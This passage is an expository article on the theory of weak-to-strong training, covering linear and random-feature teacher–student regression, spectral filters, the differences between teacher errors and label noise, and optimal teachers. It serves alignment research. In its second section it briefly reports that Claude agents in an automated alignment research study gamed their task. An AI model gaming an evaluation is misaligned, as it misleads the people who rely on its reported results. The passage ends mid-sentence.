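# Linear and Random-Feature Models of Weak-to-Strong Training

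## Training one linear model on another's predictions

Weak-to-strong training means training one machine-learning model on the output of a less capable one. The weaker model, the teacher, first learns a task from correct labels. The stronger model, the student, then learns the same task only from the teacher's predictions, including the mistaken ones. Sometimes the student still ends up more accurate than its teacher, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Much of the mathematics on the subject concerns a simplified case in which teacher and student are both linear predictors. In this case, one can write out term by term what the student inherits from the teacher.

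The name comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and let a small language model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model (that is, trained it further on one task) with correct labels and collected its predictions on held-out examples. They fine-tuned a large model on those predictions. Then they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done, and called the result the ceiling. All the models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, so the "GPT-2-level" teacher was a small relative of GPT-4 and not GPT-2 itself, as some later papers have it. To compare the three accuracies they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

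PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. Across 22 language-classification tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an added loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. On the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, typical recovery was only about 10%.

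Anthropic's 2026 study of *automated alignment researchers* still used this measure. Two researchers spent seven days on methods from the earlier literature and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. A team of Claude agents closed almost all of the remaining gap after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of research, but Anthropic also reported that the agents gamed the task in ways its staff had not anticipated.

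A positive PGR is surprising because the student minimizes the training objective by copying the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that, with infinite data, plain fitting should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their student did not imitate its teacher perfectly, but a language model experiment has too many possible causes to isolate one: the student is larger, pretraining gave it better representations, it saw a limited number of examples, and training ended after a few passes over them.

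Linear models let theorists vary these one at a time. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, asked whether a size advantage could produce weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, chose the same kind of network because strength there unambiguously means the number of units, and because they could derive explicit formulas for both models' errors. Linear models also have some empirical support. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite evidence that large pretrained models often barely change their internal features during fine-tuning, which makes fine-tuning close to a linear regression on the pretrained features. But Burns and colleagues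 got substantially larger gains when fine-tuning did change the features, so a linear theory covers at best part of the original effect.

### Two regressions in a row

A linear probe uses features from a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. For each input, the activations of a late layer form a vector of p features. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. Fitting those weights by squared error is linear regression, however complicated the map from input to features is.

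A random-feature network gets its features more cheaply. It has two layers and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j w_j σ(u_j · x), with j running from 1 to m,

where σ is a fixed function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The first-layer weights u_j come from a random draw and never change afterwards. Training touches only the output weights w_j, so this too is a linear regression, on the m features σ(u_j · x). The number m is the width: m_T for the teacher, m_S for the student.

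The two networks draw their first layers separately, so their features don't correspond, and comparing them requires a common set of coordinates. When both models share the same features, one rotates the feature vector until its entries are uncorrelated. The new axes are the principal directions, and the variances along them, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, make up the spectrum. For random-feature networks, applying the same construction to an infinitely wide network gives directions that don't depend on the random draw. These directions are functions of the input. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the leading ones are the constant and linear functions, and later ones oscillate more. Every predictor can then be written as a list of coefficients in these directions, with β_i for the target and b_i for the teacher.

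Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state the two stages in a general form that fits nearly all the later results. In stage one, the teacher fits n_T inputs labeled with the target's values, possibly with random noise added. In stage two, the teacher predicts a pseudo-label for each of n_S fresh, unlabeled inputs, and the student fits these pseudo-labels. Fresh inputs matter because a teacher that fits its training labels exactly would only reproduce those labels, including any noise, on its old inputs.

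Papers differ in the defects they allow in the teacher. Medvedev and colleagues train the teacher on unlimited true labels, so its only defect is narrow width. Moniri and Hassani give it every feature but train it on a finite set of noisy labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies sample size, width and ridge penalty together, for both teacher and student.

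### Risk, direction by direction

The risk of a predictor is its expected squared distance from the noise-free target on a new input. Because the principal directions are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish and the risk of a predictor with coefficients c_i is a plain sum:

L = Σ_i λ_i (c_i − β_i)²

An error in a coefficient thus costs in proportion to the variance of its direction. Errors in low-variance directions are cheap one by one, but there are usually a great many such directions. (Wu and colleagues rescale every direction to unit variance, which moves the factor √λ_i into the coefficients and leaves the risk unchanged.)

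Suppose now that the student copies a fraction s_i of the teacher's coefficient in direction i. The list of these fractions is the student's spectral filter, and the two risks are

L_T = Σ_i λ_i (b_i − β_i)² and L_S = Σ_i λ_i (s_i b_i − β_i)².

Expanding the squares shows that, for s_i between zero and one and a nonzero b_i, the student's error in direction i is smaller than the teacher's exactly when β_i / b_i < (1 + s_i)/2. Partial copying therefore helps only where the teacher has overshot the target. If the target has no component in a direction, the teacher's entire coefficient there is error, so any shrinkage helps. If the teacher's coefficient is already too small, shrinkage increases the error.

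### What each training rule copies

Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty ρ times the sum of squared weights. With unlimited pseudo-labels the average becomes an expectation, and in principal directions the student minimizes Σ_i λ_i (c_i − b_i)² + ρ Σ_i c_i². Setting the derivative to zero in each direction gives

c_i = b_i · λ_i / (λ_i + ρ).

The penalty ρ barely shrinks components along directions with variance far above ρ, and it shrinks those along directions with variance far below ρ almost to zero. Here ρ follows the convention of Moniri and Hassani, who add the penalty to the averaged loss. Wu and colleagues add it to the summed loss, so their penalty corresponds to n_S times ρ.

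Gradient training from zero has a similar effect without any penalty. With infinitesimal steps on half the expected squared error, each coefficient moves toward the teacher's at speed λ_i (b_i − c_i), and after time t it has reached

c_i = b_i · (1 − exp(−λ_i t)).

Medvedev and colleagues use this filter for an infinitely wide student, as do Oliveira and Paquette. Learning direction i takes time of order 1/λ_i, so a student that starts at zero and stops early still has weights near zero in the low-variance directions. This depends on the starting point as well as the stopping time, since a student that started from other weights would stay near those in the low-variance directions.

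A small example compares the two filters. It has one direction of variance 1, where target and teacher both have coefficient 1, and a hundred directions of variance 0.01, where the target has coefficient 0 and the teacher 0.3. The teacher's risk is 100 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.09. A ridge student with ρ = 0.05 copies 95% of the teacher's coefficient in the high-variance direction and 17% in each low-variance direction. Its risk is about 0.0048, close to the best any ridge penalty achieves in this example. Gradient training stopped at t = 5 copies 99.3% and 4.9%, respectively, for a risk of about 0.00026.

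The two methods differ in the strong direction, where the part that ridge fails to copy shrinks only like ρ/λ_i, while the part that gradient training fails to copy shrinks exponentially. For very small variances, the two filters agree if t = 1/ρ. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) uses this matching for ordinary regression on noisy labels and proves that the risk of gradient training is at most 1.69 times that of ridge along the whole path. This bound limits only how much worse early stopping can be than ridge. Early stopping can be much better when the spectrum has a wide gap, as in the example.

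The remaining rule is the minimum-norm interpolator, which fits every pseudo-label exactly and, if several sets of weights do so, takes the one with the smallest norm. Letting ρ go to zero gives this solution, as does running gradient training from zero weights to convergence. If teacher and student share the same p features and there are n_S ≥ p pseudo-labels in general position, only the teacher's own weights fit them all. The student is then a copy of the teacher and L_S = L_T, which is the linear version of the remark by Burns and colleagues about infinite data.

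With fewer pseudo-labels than features, the student's weight vector is the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the n_S inputs. Any part of the teacher's vector orthogonal to all of those inputs does not affect the labels, and the minimum-norm solution sets it to zero. For Gaussian inputs, Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the average fraction of the teacher's coefficient that the student keeps in each direction. Each fraction is strictly between zero and one, directions with lower variance never have larger fractions, and the fractions add up to n_S. With 500 features of equal variance and 200 pseudo-labels, the student keeps an average of 0.4 of the teacher's coefficient in every direction. With unequal variances, the fractions still add up to 200, but they are larger in the high-variance directions.

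Those fractions are averages. In any single draw, the projection also mixes directions, so some of the teacher's coefficient in one direction leaks into the student's coefficient in another, which adds further error.

### Bias, variance and effective ridge

Repeating the whole procedure many times, with new inputs, label noise and random first layers each time, would separate systematic from accidental error. The bias (strictly, the squared bias) is the squared distance between the average predictor and the target. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictors and the average predictor. The expected risk is the sum of the two.

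The split explains why a student has anything to gain. Let the teacher's coefficient b_i be right on average but scatter around β_i with variance v_i. Copying a fraction s_i then costs, in expectation, λ_i [(1 − s_i)² β_i² + s_i² v_i], and the cheapest fraction is

s_i = β_i² / (β_i² + v_i),

which is below one whenever there is any scatter. A teacher that is noisy but unbiased therefore always leaves room for improvement by partial copying. The difficulty is that a ridge penalty or a stopping time is one number for all directions, and the student's training data reveal neither β_i nor v_i. How near it comes to the ideal fractions depends on how well the spectrum happens to sort signal from error.

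At training time t = 0, the student predicts zero everywhere and its error is all bias. Oliveira and Paquette show that as t grows, the bias falls and the variance rises, until at convergence the student's risk equals the teacher's. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the pseudo-labels add no label noise of their own, so the only label noise that reaches the student is what the teacher picked up in stage one.

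The risk of any one trained model still depends on the luck of the draw. In large problems most of the luck averages out and the risk settles near a fixed number. A deterministic equivalent is a formula for that number which contains the spectrum, the target's coefficients and counts such as n_S and m_T, but no random matrices. The randomness survives only as an effective ridge, a penalty that nobody imposed and that one finds by solving an equation. For the minimum-norm interpolator on n_S < p pseudo-labels, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, obtain it as the number τ that satisfies

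Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + τ) = n_S.

The average student then has coefficients b_i · λ_i / (λ_i + τ). This is the ridge filter with τ in place of ρ, so scarce data shrink the student much as a ridge penalty would, apart from the leakage. For 500 directions of variance 1 and 200 pseudo-labels, the equation becomes 500/(1 + τ) = 200, so τ = 1.5 and the retained fraction is 1/2.5 = 0.4, which matches the budget above.

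Limited width works the same way. For a teacher with m_T random features and unlimited true labels, Oliveira and Paquette solve the same equation with m_T on the right-hand side and call the solution ν, which is roughly the m_T-th largest variance. The teacher's risk is then approximately Σ_i λ_i β_i² · ν/(λ_i + ν). The teacher captures the target well in directions with variance well above ν and mostly misses it in the rest.

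A two-stage formula has to combine the teacher's effective ridge with the student's own filter, and some of these formulas are proven more fully than others. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on how far their formula can be from the student's actual risk. Oliveira and Paquette assume that their formula matches the actual risk in the limit for ReLU networks, and support this assumption with simulations that closely match the formula.

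### Better than what?

A student can succeed by one standard and fail by another, and three standards recur in this literature.

In the strict sense, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student's risk is lower than its teacher's, L_S < L_T. Medvedev and colleagues adapt PGR to this setting by replacing accuracy with risk. Since the ceiling's risk cannot be negative, PGR is at least (L_T − L_S)/L_T, which is about 0.95 for the ridge student in the example above. They also point out that near one, PGR changes little even when the student's risk changes a lot. If the teacher's risk is 0.01, a student with a risk of 0.001 has a PGR of at least 0.90, and a student with a tenth of that risk has a PGR of at least 0.99.

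Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with the same student trained on true labels for the same number of inputs, which is the ceiling in the original experiment. In regression, a student trained on pseudo-labels can sometimes beat this ceiling, because true labels may carry noise that the teacher's predictions lack. This comparison is independent of the one with the teacher. For example, if the teacher equaled the target, its risk would be zero and no student could beat it, but a student trained on its noise-free predictions would on average do better than one trained on noisy true labels.

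The most demanding benchmark is the minimax rate, the fastest decay of risk that any method can guarantee over a given class of targets. Wu and colleagues use the standard source and capacity conditions, under which the spectrum falls as i^(−a) and the target's share of the signal in direction i, λ_i β_i², falls as i^(−(1+2ar)), with a larger r for a smoother target. The minimax rate under these conditions is n_T^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). For a = 2 and r = 1/2, the risk can fall as n_T^(−2/3), so ten times as many true labels cut it by a factor of about 4.6.

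The minimax rate depends only on n_T, the number of labels used to train the teacher. The pseudo-labels contain no information about the target beyond what the teacher extracted from its own data, so training the teacher and then the student is one method of learning from n_T labels, and the bound applies to it. A student that halves its teacher's risk at every sample size passes the first test but does not change the scaling exponent. The student can improve the exponent only if the teacher learns more slowly than the minimax rate. If the teacher already achieves that rate, the student can improve only the constant.

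## Why a teacher's errors differ from random label noise

Statisticians knew long before the term "weak-to-strong training" existed that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Ridge penalties and early stopping help, and several theorems from before 2023 quantify how much. Most of these theorems assume that the errors in different labels are independent and average to zero at every input. A teacher's errors have neither property, because the teacher gives the same input the same wrong label every time and usually gives similar inputs similarly wrong labels.

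### Noisy labels before 2023

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, compared two runs of gradient descent on a model with fixed features, both starting from zero. One run uses the whole population of inputs and labels, and the other uses a sample of n noisy labels. The population run converges to the average label at each input. The sample run stays close to the population run at first, then moves away from it and usually ends up fitting the noise. Stopping early keeps the two runs close but leaves some bias, because the population run has not yet converged.

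The stopping time depends on the number of labels, n. With constant step sizes and a target of smoothness r (the r of the source condition), Yao and colleagues stop after about n^(1/(2r+2)) steps, and the squared error then falls at least as fast as n^(−r/(r+1)). They note that this rate is not the best possible. For r = 1, training on 10,000 times as many labels takes ten times as many steps and reduces the error bound by a factor of 100.

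*Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives a stopping rule that reaches the minimax rate for several classes of targets and needs no held-out data. The rule uses the spectrum of the training inputs and the noise level σ to find the step at which further training would add more variance than the bias it removes. It allows more steps when there are more labels or less noise. In one simulation, with 100 labels and noise of variance 1, the error fell for roughly 20 steps and then rose.

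A student trained on pseudo-labels can satisfy the assumptions of both papers, but the theorems then guarantee only that the student approaches the teacher, because the average label at each input is the teacher's prediction. The noise level σ is zero because the teacher always gives the same input the same label, so the stopping time of Raskutti and colleagues is infinite.

Label errors do not always have to be independent for a network to correct them. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) allows the wrong labels to be chosen in any way, as long as they are a small enough minority in each cluster of inputs. The inputs fall into K tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster share one true label. If the possible labels are −1 and 1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. After at most on the order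 of K steps, a sufficiently wide network predicts the true label for every input near a cluster center, including the training inputs with wrong labels. The network has one hidden layer and its first layer is trained, so it is not a random-feature network. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits with half of the labels randomized, a network stopped early still predicted the true digit for nearly all of the training images.

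The explanation is similar to the one for spectral filters in the linear case. Small changes to the weights move the network's predictions a lot in some directions and very little in others. The correct part of the labels lies in the first group of directions and the corrupted part in the second, because fitting the corrupted part requires different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Gradient descent therefore learns the correct part in a few steps and needs far more to fit the rest. This separation fails when a teacher mislabels an entire cluster, as it may if it systematically gets one kind of input wrong. The student then learns the wrong labels as fast as it would have learned the correct ones, because they vary just as smoothly across inputs.

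One line of work from this period, self-distillation, did use labels produced by a model. A second model with the same architecture trains on the first model's predictions, usually for the same inputs and sometimes over several rounds. This often improved accuracy on held-out data, which was puzzling because no new information enters after the first round. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained the improvement for regression with a penalty on the fitted function. Each round multiplies the labels' component in a principal direction by a further factor of d/(d + c), where d is the variance of the training features along that direction and c is the round's penalty.

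Suppose c is 0.1 in every round, and consider directions with d = 1 and d = 0.01. The first model keeps 91% of the labels' component in the high-variance direction and 9.1% in the low-variance one. The second model keeps 83% and 0.83%, and the third keeps 75% and 0.08%. A single fit with a larger penalty can't reproduce this, because the penalty that keeps 83% of the first component still keeps 4.5% of the second. Mobahi and colleagues instead set c anew in each round to reach a fixed training error, and they show that the solution eventually collapses to zero. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more rounds lead to underfitting.

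The second model is already close to a weak-to-strong student, but it is trained only on the inputs used to train the first. It can improve on the first model by shrinking it further, even though its labels contain errors that averaging cannot remove. If neither round has a penalty, every fraction is one and the second model reproduces the first model's predictions on the training inputs.

### Noise averages out and teacher errors do not

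The difference between the two kinds of error follows from a short calculation. Let a student train on n_S labels with spectral filter s_i, where n_S is much larger than the number of directions the student fits. Suppose first that each label is the true value plus independent noise of variance σ².

The student estimates its coefficient in direction i from the average product of label and feature. The noise changes this average by a random amount with variance λ_i σ²/n_S. An unregularized fit would divide the average by λ_i, and the filter multiplies the result by s_i, so the noise in the fitted coefficient has variance s_i² σ²/(λ_i n_S). An error in this coefficient costs λ_i times its square. The factors of λ_i cancel, and the noise adds

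(σ²/n_S) Σ_i s_i²

to the risk. Before filtering, every direction receives the same amount of noise, σ²/n_S, whatever its variance. If the target lies in a few high-variance directions, most of the noise is therefore somewhere else, and a filter can remove it cheaply.

Now let the labels come from a teacher. The error at an input is the teacher's prediction minus the target, and in direction i its coefficient is b_i − β_i. The average product of this error with feature i approaches λ_i (b_i − β_i), which is a fixed number. Dividing by λ_i and filtering leaves s_i (b_i − β_i) in the student's coefficient, and the inherited errors add

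Σ_i λ_i s_i² (b_i − β_i)²

to the risk. There is no n_S in this expression. A million pseudo-labels reduce it no further than a thousand did.

Shrinking the true signal adds Σ_i λ_i (1 − s_i)² β_i² to the error, as it would with any labels. The error for a particular teacher also includes a cross term, −2 Σ_i λ_i s_i (1 − s_i) β_i (b_i − β_i), which averages to zero over teachers that overshoot and undershoot the target equally.

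The two kinds of error call for different regularization as data accumulate. Against independent noise, the best fraction to keep is

s_i = λ_i β_i² / (λ_i β_i² + σ²/n_S),

which approaches one in every direction that contains signal. Against teacher errors of variance v_i, it stays at the earlier β_i²/(β_i² + v_i), however many pseudo-labels there are. So the usual advice to regularize less as the data grow, which is sound for noisy labels, leads a student to copy its teacher.

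Adding pseudo-labels reduces the sampling error that separates the student from the filtered teacher, but it often weakens the filter as well. If the ridge penalty has a fixed coefficient and is added to the summed loss, its share of the objective shrinks as 1/n_S and every s_i tends to one. Testing the student on held-out pseudo-labels would not reveal this problem, because a perfect copy of the teacher scores best on them. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large empirical study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labeled examples beyond some point drove the student's advantage toward zero.

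Independent noise averages out only if Σ_i s_i² grows more slowly than n_S. A minimum-norm interpolator with unlimited features violates this condition because it uses additional directions to fit each additional label. Ildiz and colleagues give the noise term as σ²Ω/(1 − Ω), where Ω = Σ_i s_i²/n_S, which reduces to the expression above when Ω is small. For a spectrum that decays as i^(−a), the interpolator's Ω tends to (a − 1)/a. The noise then adds (a − 1)σ² to the risk however many labels there are, which equals the full noise variance when a = 2.

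### The same error in two places

A numerical example shows why it matters which directions contain the teacher's errors. One direction has variance 1 and contains the whole signal, with β = 1. The teacher's coefficient there is right on average and has error variance 0.01. Another hundred directions each have variance 0.01 and contain no signal, and the teacher's coefficient in each has error variance 0.1. The teacher's risk is 0.01 + 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.11, and 0.1 of that comes from the directions without signal.

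With unlimited pseudo-labels, a ridge student with penalty 0.1 copies 91% of the teacher's coefficient in the signal direction and 9.1% in each of the others. Shrinking the signal adds 0.0083 to the student's risk. Error inherited from the teacher adds another 0.0083 in the signal direction but only 0.0008 across the other hundred directions, for a total risk of about 0.017. The best penalty, about 0.055, would reduce the total to 0.014. A student stopped at t = 5 copies 99.3% in the signal direction and 4.9% in each of the others, as in the earlier example. Its risk is about 0.010, nearly all of it from the teacher's error in the signal direction. A fully trained student copies every coefficient completely, so it has the same risk as the teacher, 0.11.

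Now suppose the teacher's entire error lies in the signal direction. The teacher's coefficient has error variance 0.11 in that direction and is exactly zero in all others, so the teacher's risk is unchanged. The table gives the students' risks in both cases. For comparison, the last column gives the risks when students train on 10,000 true labels with independent noise of variance 0.11 instead of the teacher's labels.

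| | Error mostly outside the signal direction | Error all in the signal direction | Independent noise, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the labels | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ridge student, penalty 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.0083 |
| Student stopped at t = 5 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.00006 |
| Fully trained student | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |

Moving the error almost eliminates the gain. Early stopping, which had cut the risk by a factor of eleven, now cuts it by about 1%. The ridge student cuts it by about 10%, but only because its stronger shrinkage happens to be close to ideal for a coefficient this uncertain. No other filter could improve noticeably on 0.099.

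Even this small gain is an average over teachers that err in either direction. If a teacher undershoots, with a coefficient of 0.67 instead of 1, the ridge student shrinks the coefficient further and has a risk of 0.154, compared with the teacher's 0.11. If the teacher overshoots by the same amount, the student's risk is 0.044. Undershooting is more likely if the teacher was also trained with a penalty.

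In the last column, the fully trained student has a hundredth of the labels' error and does better than the ridge student, whose remaining risk comes almost entirely from shrinking the signal. With a million labels, the fully trained student's risk would fall to about 0.00001, while the risk of the student stopped at t = 5 would level off near 0.00005. With a teacher's labels, the fully trained student's risk stays at 0.11.

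### Errors the student cannot represent

The analysis so far assumes that the student can represent the teacher's prediction exactly. If it cannot, the teacher's prediction is the sum of the best approximation that the student's features allow and a remainder whose average product with every feature is zero. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the remainder has no effect on the student's weights. In a finite sample, the average products are not exactly zero, and the remainder disturbs the fit much as noise would. Its mean square takes the place of σ², and its contribution to the risk again falls as 1/n_S.

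With Gaussian inputs and linear features, the part of the teacher's error that is uncorrelated with the student's features behaves exactly like random label noise, because uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. This applies to the second model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, in which teacher and student have separate random linear features. When the student's width is the limiting factor in that model, additional pseudo-labels only reduce estimation noise. With ReLU features, this part of the error is still uncorrelated with the student's features but depends on the input, so treating it as noise is an approximation.

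In the first version of the example, suppose the student has only the signal feature and the inputs are Gaussian. The teacher's errors in the other hundred directions then act as label noise of variance 0.1. A student trained to convergence on 100 pseudo-labels has a risk of about 0.011, and with unlimited pseudo-labels it reaches 0.010 without any penalty or early stopping. In this limit, by the Pythagorean theorem, the teacher's risk of 0.11 is the sum of the student's risk, 0.01, and the student's misfit to the teacher, 0.10, so the student's gain equals its misfit. This holds whenever the student can represent the target. According to Medvedev and colleagues, Charikar and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024, in which the student's misfit to the teacher's labels measures its gain. According to Wu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues showed in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalization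 occurs when the student can represent only a small part of the teacher's mistakes.

A stronger student usually has less of this protection, because its additional features let it represent more of the teacher's errors as well as more of the target. The infinitely wide student of Medvedev and colleagues can represent its teacher completely, including its errors. But if a student's features can't represent part of the target, the student loses that part along with the errors.

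### Which later models add fresh noise

Later analyses differ in whether the pseudo-labels contain any independent noise at all.

| Analysis | Fresh noise on the pseudo-labels? | Source of the teacher's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ildiz and colleagues | Yes, Gaussian | Arbitrary in the main results; limited, noisy true labels in the two-stage model |
| Medvedev and colleagues | No | Narrow width |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Limited, noisy true labels; narrow width; ridge penalty |
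| Zeinalpour and Najafi, shared features | No | Limited, noisy true labels |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, separate random features | No | Narrow width |

Ildiz and colleagues add noise to the pseudo-labels to make a fair comparison with training on true labels. Both sets of labels then have the same noise variance, so any advantage of the pseudo-labels in their model must come from the teacher's coefficients rather than from cleaner labels.

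In the models without fresh noise, the student has no independent label errors to average away, so a proof that the student improves must show where in the spectrum the teacher's errors lie. Medvedev and colleagues say the difficult part of their argument is showing that a large share of a narrow teacher's error lies in low-variance directions.

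## The best teacher for a student that fits its labels exactly (2024)

How much a student can gain depends on where in the spectrum its teacher's errors lie. In October 2024, Ildiz and colleagues fixed the student's training rule, let the teacher have any coefficients, and solved for the ones that give the student the lowest risk. These usually differ from the true coefficients, because a teacher that is wrong in suitable directions can train a better student than true labels can. But even with the best possible teacher, the student has the same scaling exponent as with true labels. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025.

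### The student's risk under any teacher

The student is a minimum-norm interpolator with p features and n_S pseudo-labels, where n_S is smaller than p. The inputs are Gaussian, and the pseudo-labels carry independent noise with variance σ², the same noise variance as in the true labels used for comparison. The student fits every label exactly, including the teacher's mistakes and the noise, whereas many explanations of weak-to-strong training credit the student with not fitting its teacher's mistakes.

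Han and Xu had already worked out how the weights of such an interpolator vary from one training sample to the next, in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023). The risk formula follows from their theorem in a few steps. As before, the effective ridge τ solves Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = n_S. Let

ζ_i = τ/(λ_i + τ)

be the fraction of the teacher's coefficient that the student loses, on average, in direction i. It keeps the other 1 − ζ_i, which is the spectral filter s_i of the earlier sections. In large problems, the student's coefficient behaves like

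c_i = (1 − ζ_i) · (b_i + g_i √(E/(n_S λ_i))),

where the g_i are independent standard normal variables and E is the student's mean squared error on a fresh pseudo-label.

The random part has the same form as in the earlier calculation for independent label noise, with E in place of σ². E is larger than σ² because the student misses part of the teacher's function. That part still affects the labels, and fitting every label exactly turns its effect into random error spread over the directions, which is the leakage mentioned earlier.

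Weighting the squared errors by λ_i and adding them up gives

L_S = Σ_i λ_i ((1 − ζ_i) b_i − β_i)² + Ω E, with Ω = (1/n_S) Σ_i (1 − ζ_i)².

The sum is the bias and ΩE is the variance. The fractions 1 − ζ_i add up to n_S, which makes Ω their average, weighting each by its own size, so Ω lies between zero and one.

E itself depends on the variance. It consists of the label noise, the average student's distance from the teacher, and the student's scatter around its average:

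E = σ² + Σ_i λ_i ζ_i² b_i² + Ω E.

Solving for E and substituting gives the full formula:

L_S = Σ_i λ_i ((1 − ζ_i) b_i − β_i)² + Ω/(1 − Ω) · (σ² + Σ_i λ_i ζ_i² b_i²).

With true labels, b_i equals β_i and the formula shortens to (σ²Ω + Σ_i λ_i ζ_i² β_i²)/(1 − Ω).

Ildiz and colleagues prove that the actual risk differs from the formula by more than ε with probability at most C p exp(−pε⁴/C). The constant C depends on bounds on the noise, the ratio p/n_S, and the largest and smallest variances in the spectrum. In a power-law spectrum, the smallest variances tend to zero as the number of features grows, which violates the lower bound on the variances. For their power-law results, they therefore use the formula as an estimate, as several earlier papers do. The formula closely matches their simulations with 500 features.

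### Exaggerating the strong directions and shrinking the weak ones

The label noise adds the same amount to the risk whatever the teacher is. The rest of the formula is a sum with one quadratic function of b_i per direction, so one can minimize over each coefficient separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best teacher:

b_i = β_i · (1 − ζ_i) / ((1 − ζ_i)² + Ω ζ_i²/(1 − Ω)).

The factor multiplying β_i exceeds one exactly when 1 − ζ_i > Ω, meaning that the student keeps more than the weighted average fraction in direction i. The best teacher exaggerates the target in these high-variance directions and shrinks it in the rest.

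The best teacher coefficient balances bias against variance. A coefficient of β_i/(1 − ζ_i) would remove the bias, because it offsets the student's shrinkage and makes the average student match the target exactly. The variance is lowest when the coefficient is zero, because the labels then contain no signal for the student to miss. In a direction where the student keeps 95% of the coefficient, full correction enlarges it by only about 5%, which adds little variance. Where the student keeps 1%, full correction multiplies the coefficient by 100 and the student misses 99% of the result. This adds so much variance that the teacher does better to leave out most of the signal.

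The effect on the student is a sharper filter. With true labels, its average coefficient is β_i/(1 + τ/λ_i). With the best teacher, it is

β_i / (1 + Ω/(1 − Ω) · (τ/λ_i)²).

The ratio τ/λ_i is now squared, so the student comes closer to the full coefficient where λ_i is far above τ and closer to zero where λ_i is far below it. On average, the student still never overshoots the full coefficient, even in directions where its teacher does.

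If all the variances are equal, the best teacher is the truth. In the earlier example with 500 equal variances and 200 labels, the student keeps 0.4 of every coefficient, and Ω is also 0.4. Suppose the teacher multiplies every target coefficient by a factor g. Without noise, the student's risk, as a share of the target's total variance, is then

0.4g² − 0.8g + 1.

The minimum risk is 0.6, at g = 1. Full correction, with g = 2.5, gives a risk of 1.5, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

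Without noise, the student's weight vector is the projection of the teacher's onto the span of the training inputs. When all variances are equal, risk is proportional to squared distance from the target, and the closest point in the span is the target's own projection. True labels therefore produce the best student available from those inputs, whichever inputs are drawn. When the variances differ, risk weights some directions more than others, and the target's projection is generally no longer the point with the lowest risk, so other labels can do better. Ildiz and colleagues show that the best teacher's coefficients equal the target's for every target only if all variances are equal.

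The truth is also best when the labels outnumber the features. The student then recovers the teacher's coefficients completely, apart from noise, so there is no shrinkage to correct. Its risk is approximately

Σ_i λ_i (b_i − β_i)² + σ² p/(n_S − p),

and any departure from the true coefficients adds to it. The advantage over true labels thus exists only for a student with more features than examples.

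The formula for the best teacher also holds for a student with a ridge penalty ρ, if τ instead solves Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = n_S (1 − ρ/τ). The penalty makes τ larger. The best teacher then exaggerates somewhat to offset the penalty, even with a flat spectrum.

### A teacher that has fewer features

Ildiz and colleagues represent a weak model as a teacher that uses only a subset of the principal directions. Its coefficients are the true ones in those directions and zero in all others, as they would be if it had trained on unlimited true labels with only those features. The researchers then ask which directions the teacher should keep.

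Ignoring label noise, a direction that the teacher keeps adds λ_i β_i² ζ_i²/(1 − Ω) to the student's risk. A direction that it drops adds λ_i β_i², because the student learns nothing there. Keeping a direction is therefore better exactly when ζ_i² < 1 − Ω, or equivalently when

1 − ζ_i² > Ω.

This condition is looser than 1 − ζ_i > Ω, so the best subset includes some directions in which the unrestricted best teacher would shrink the target. The student's risk is quadratic in b_i and therefore symmetric around the best coefficient, so keeping the true coefficient is better than setting it to zero whenever the best coefficient is more than half the true one.

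A teacher with fewer features can beat true labels because signal that the student fails to learn adds variance. Suppose Ω is one half and the student keeps 9% of the coefficient in some direction. With true labels, the bias in that direction is about 82% of the signal, and the part the student misses adds roughly another 82% as variance. The total is 1.65 times the error from ignoring the direction altogether. Dropping the direction from the labels raises the bias to 100% but removes the variance, so the total error is lower.

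The teacher in this construction is weak in the sense that it has fewer features than the student, but its student never surpasses it. The teacher's risk is the sum of λ_i β_i² over the dropped directions, and the student inherits this loss in full. The student's risk is

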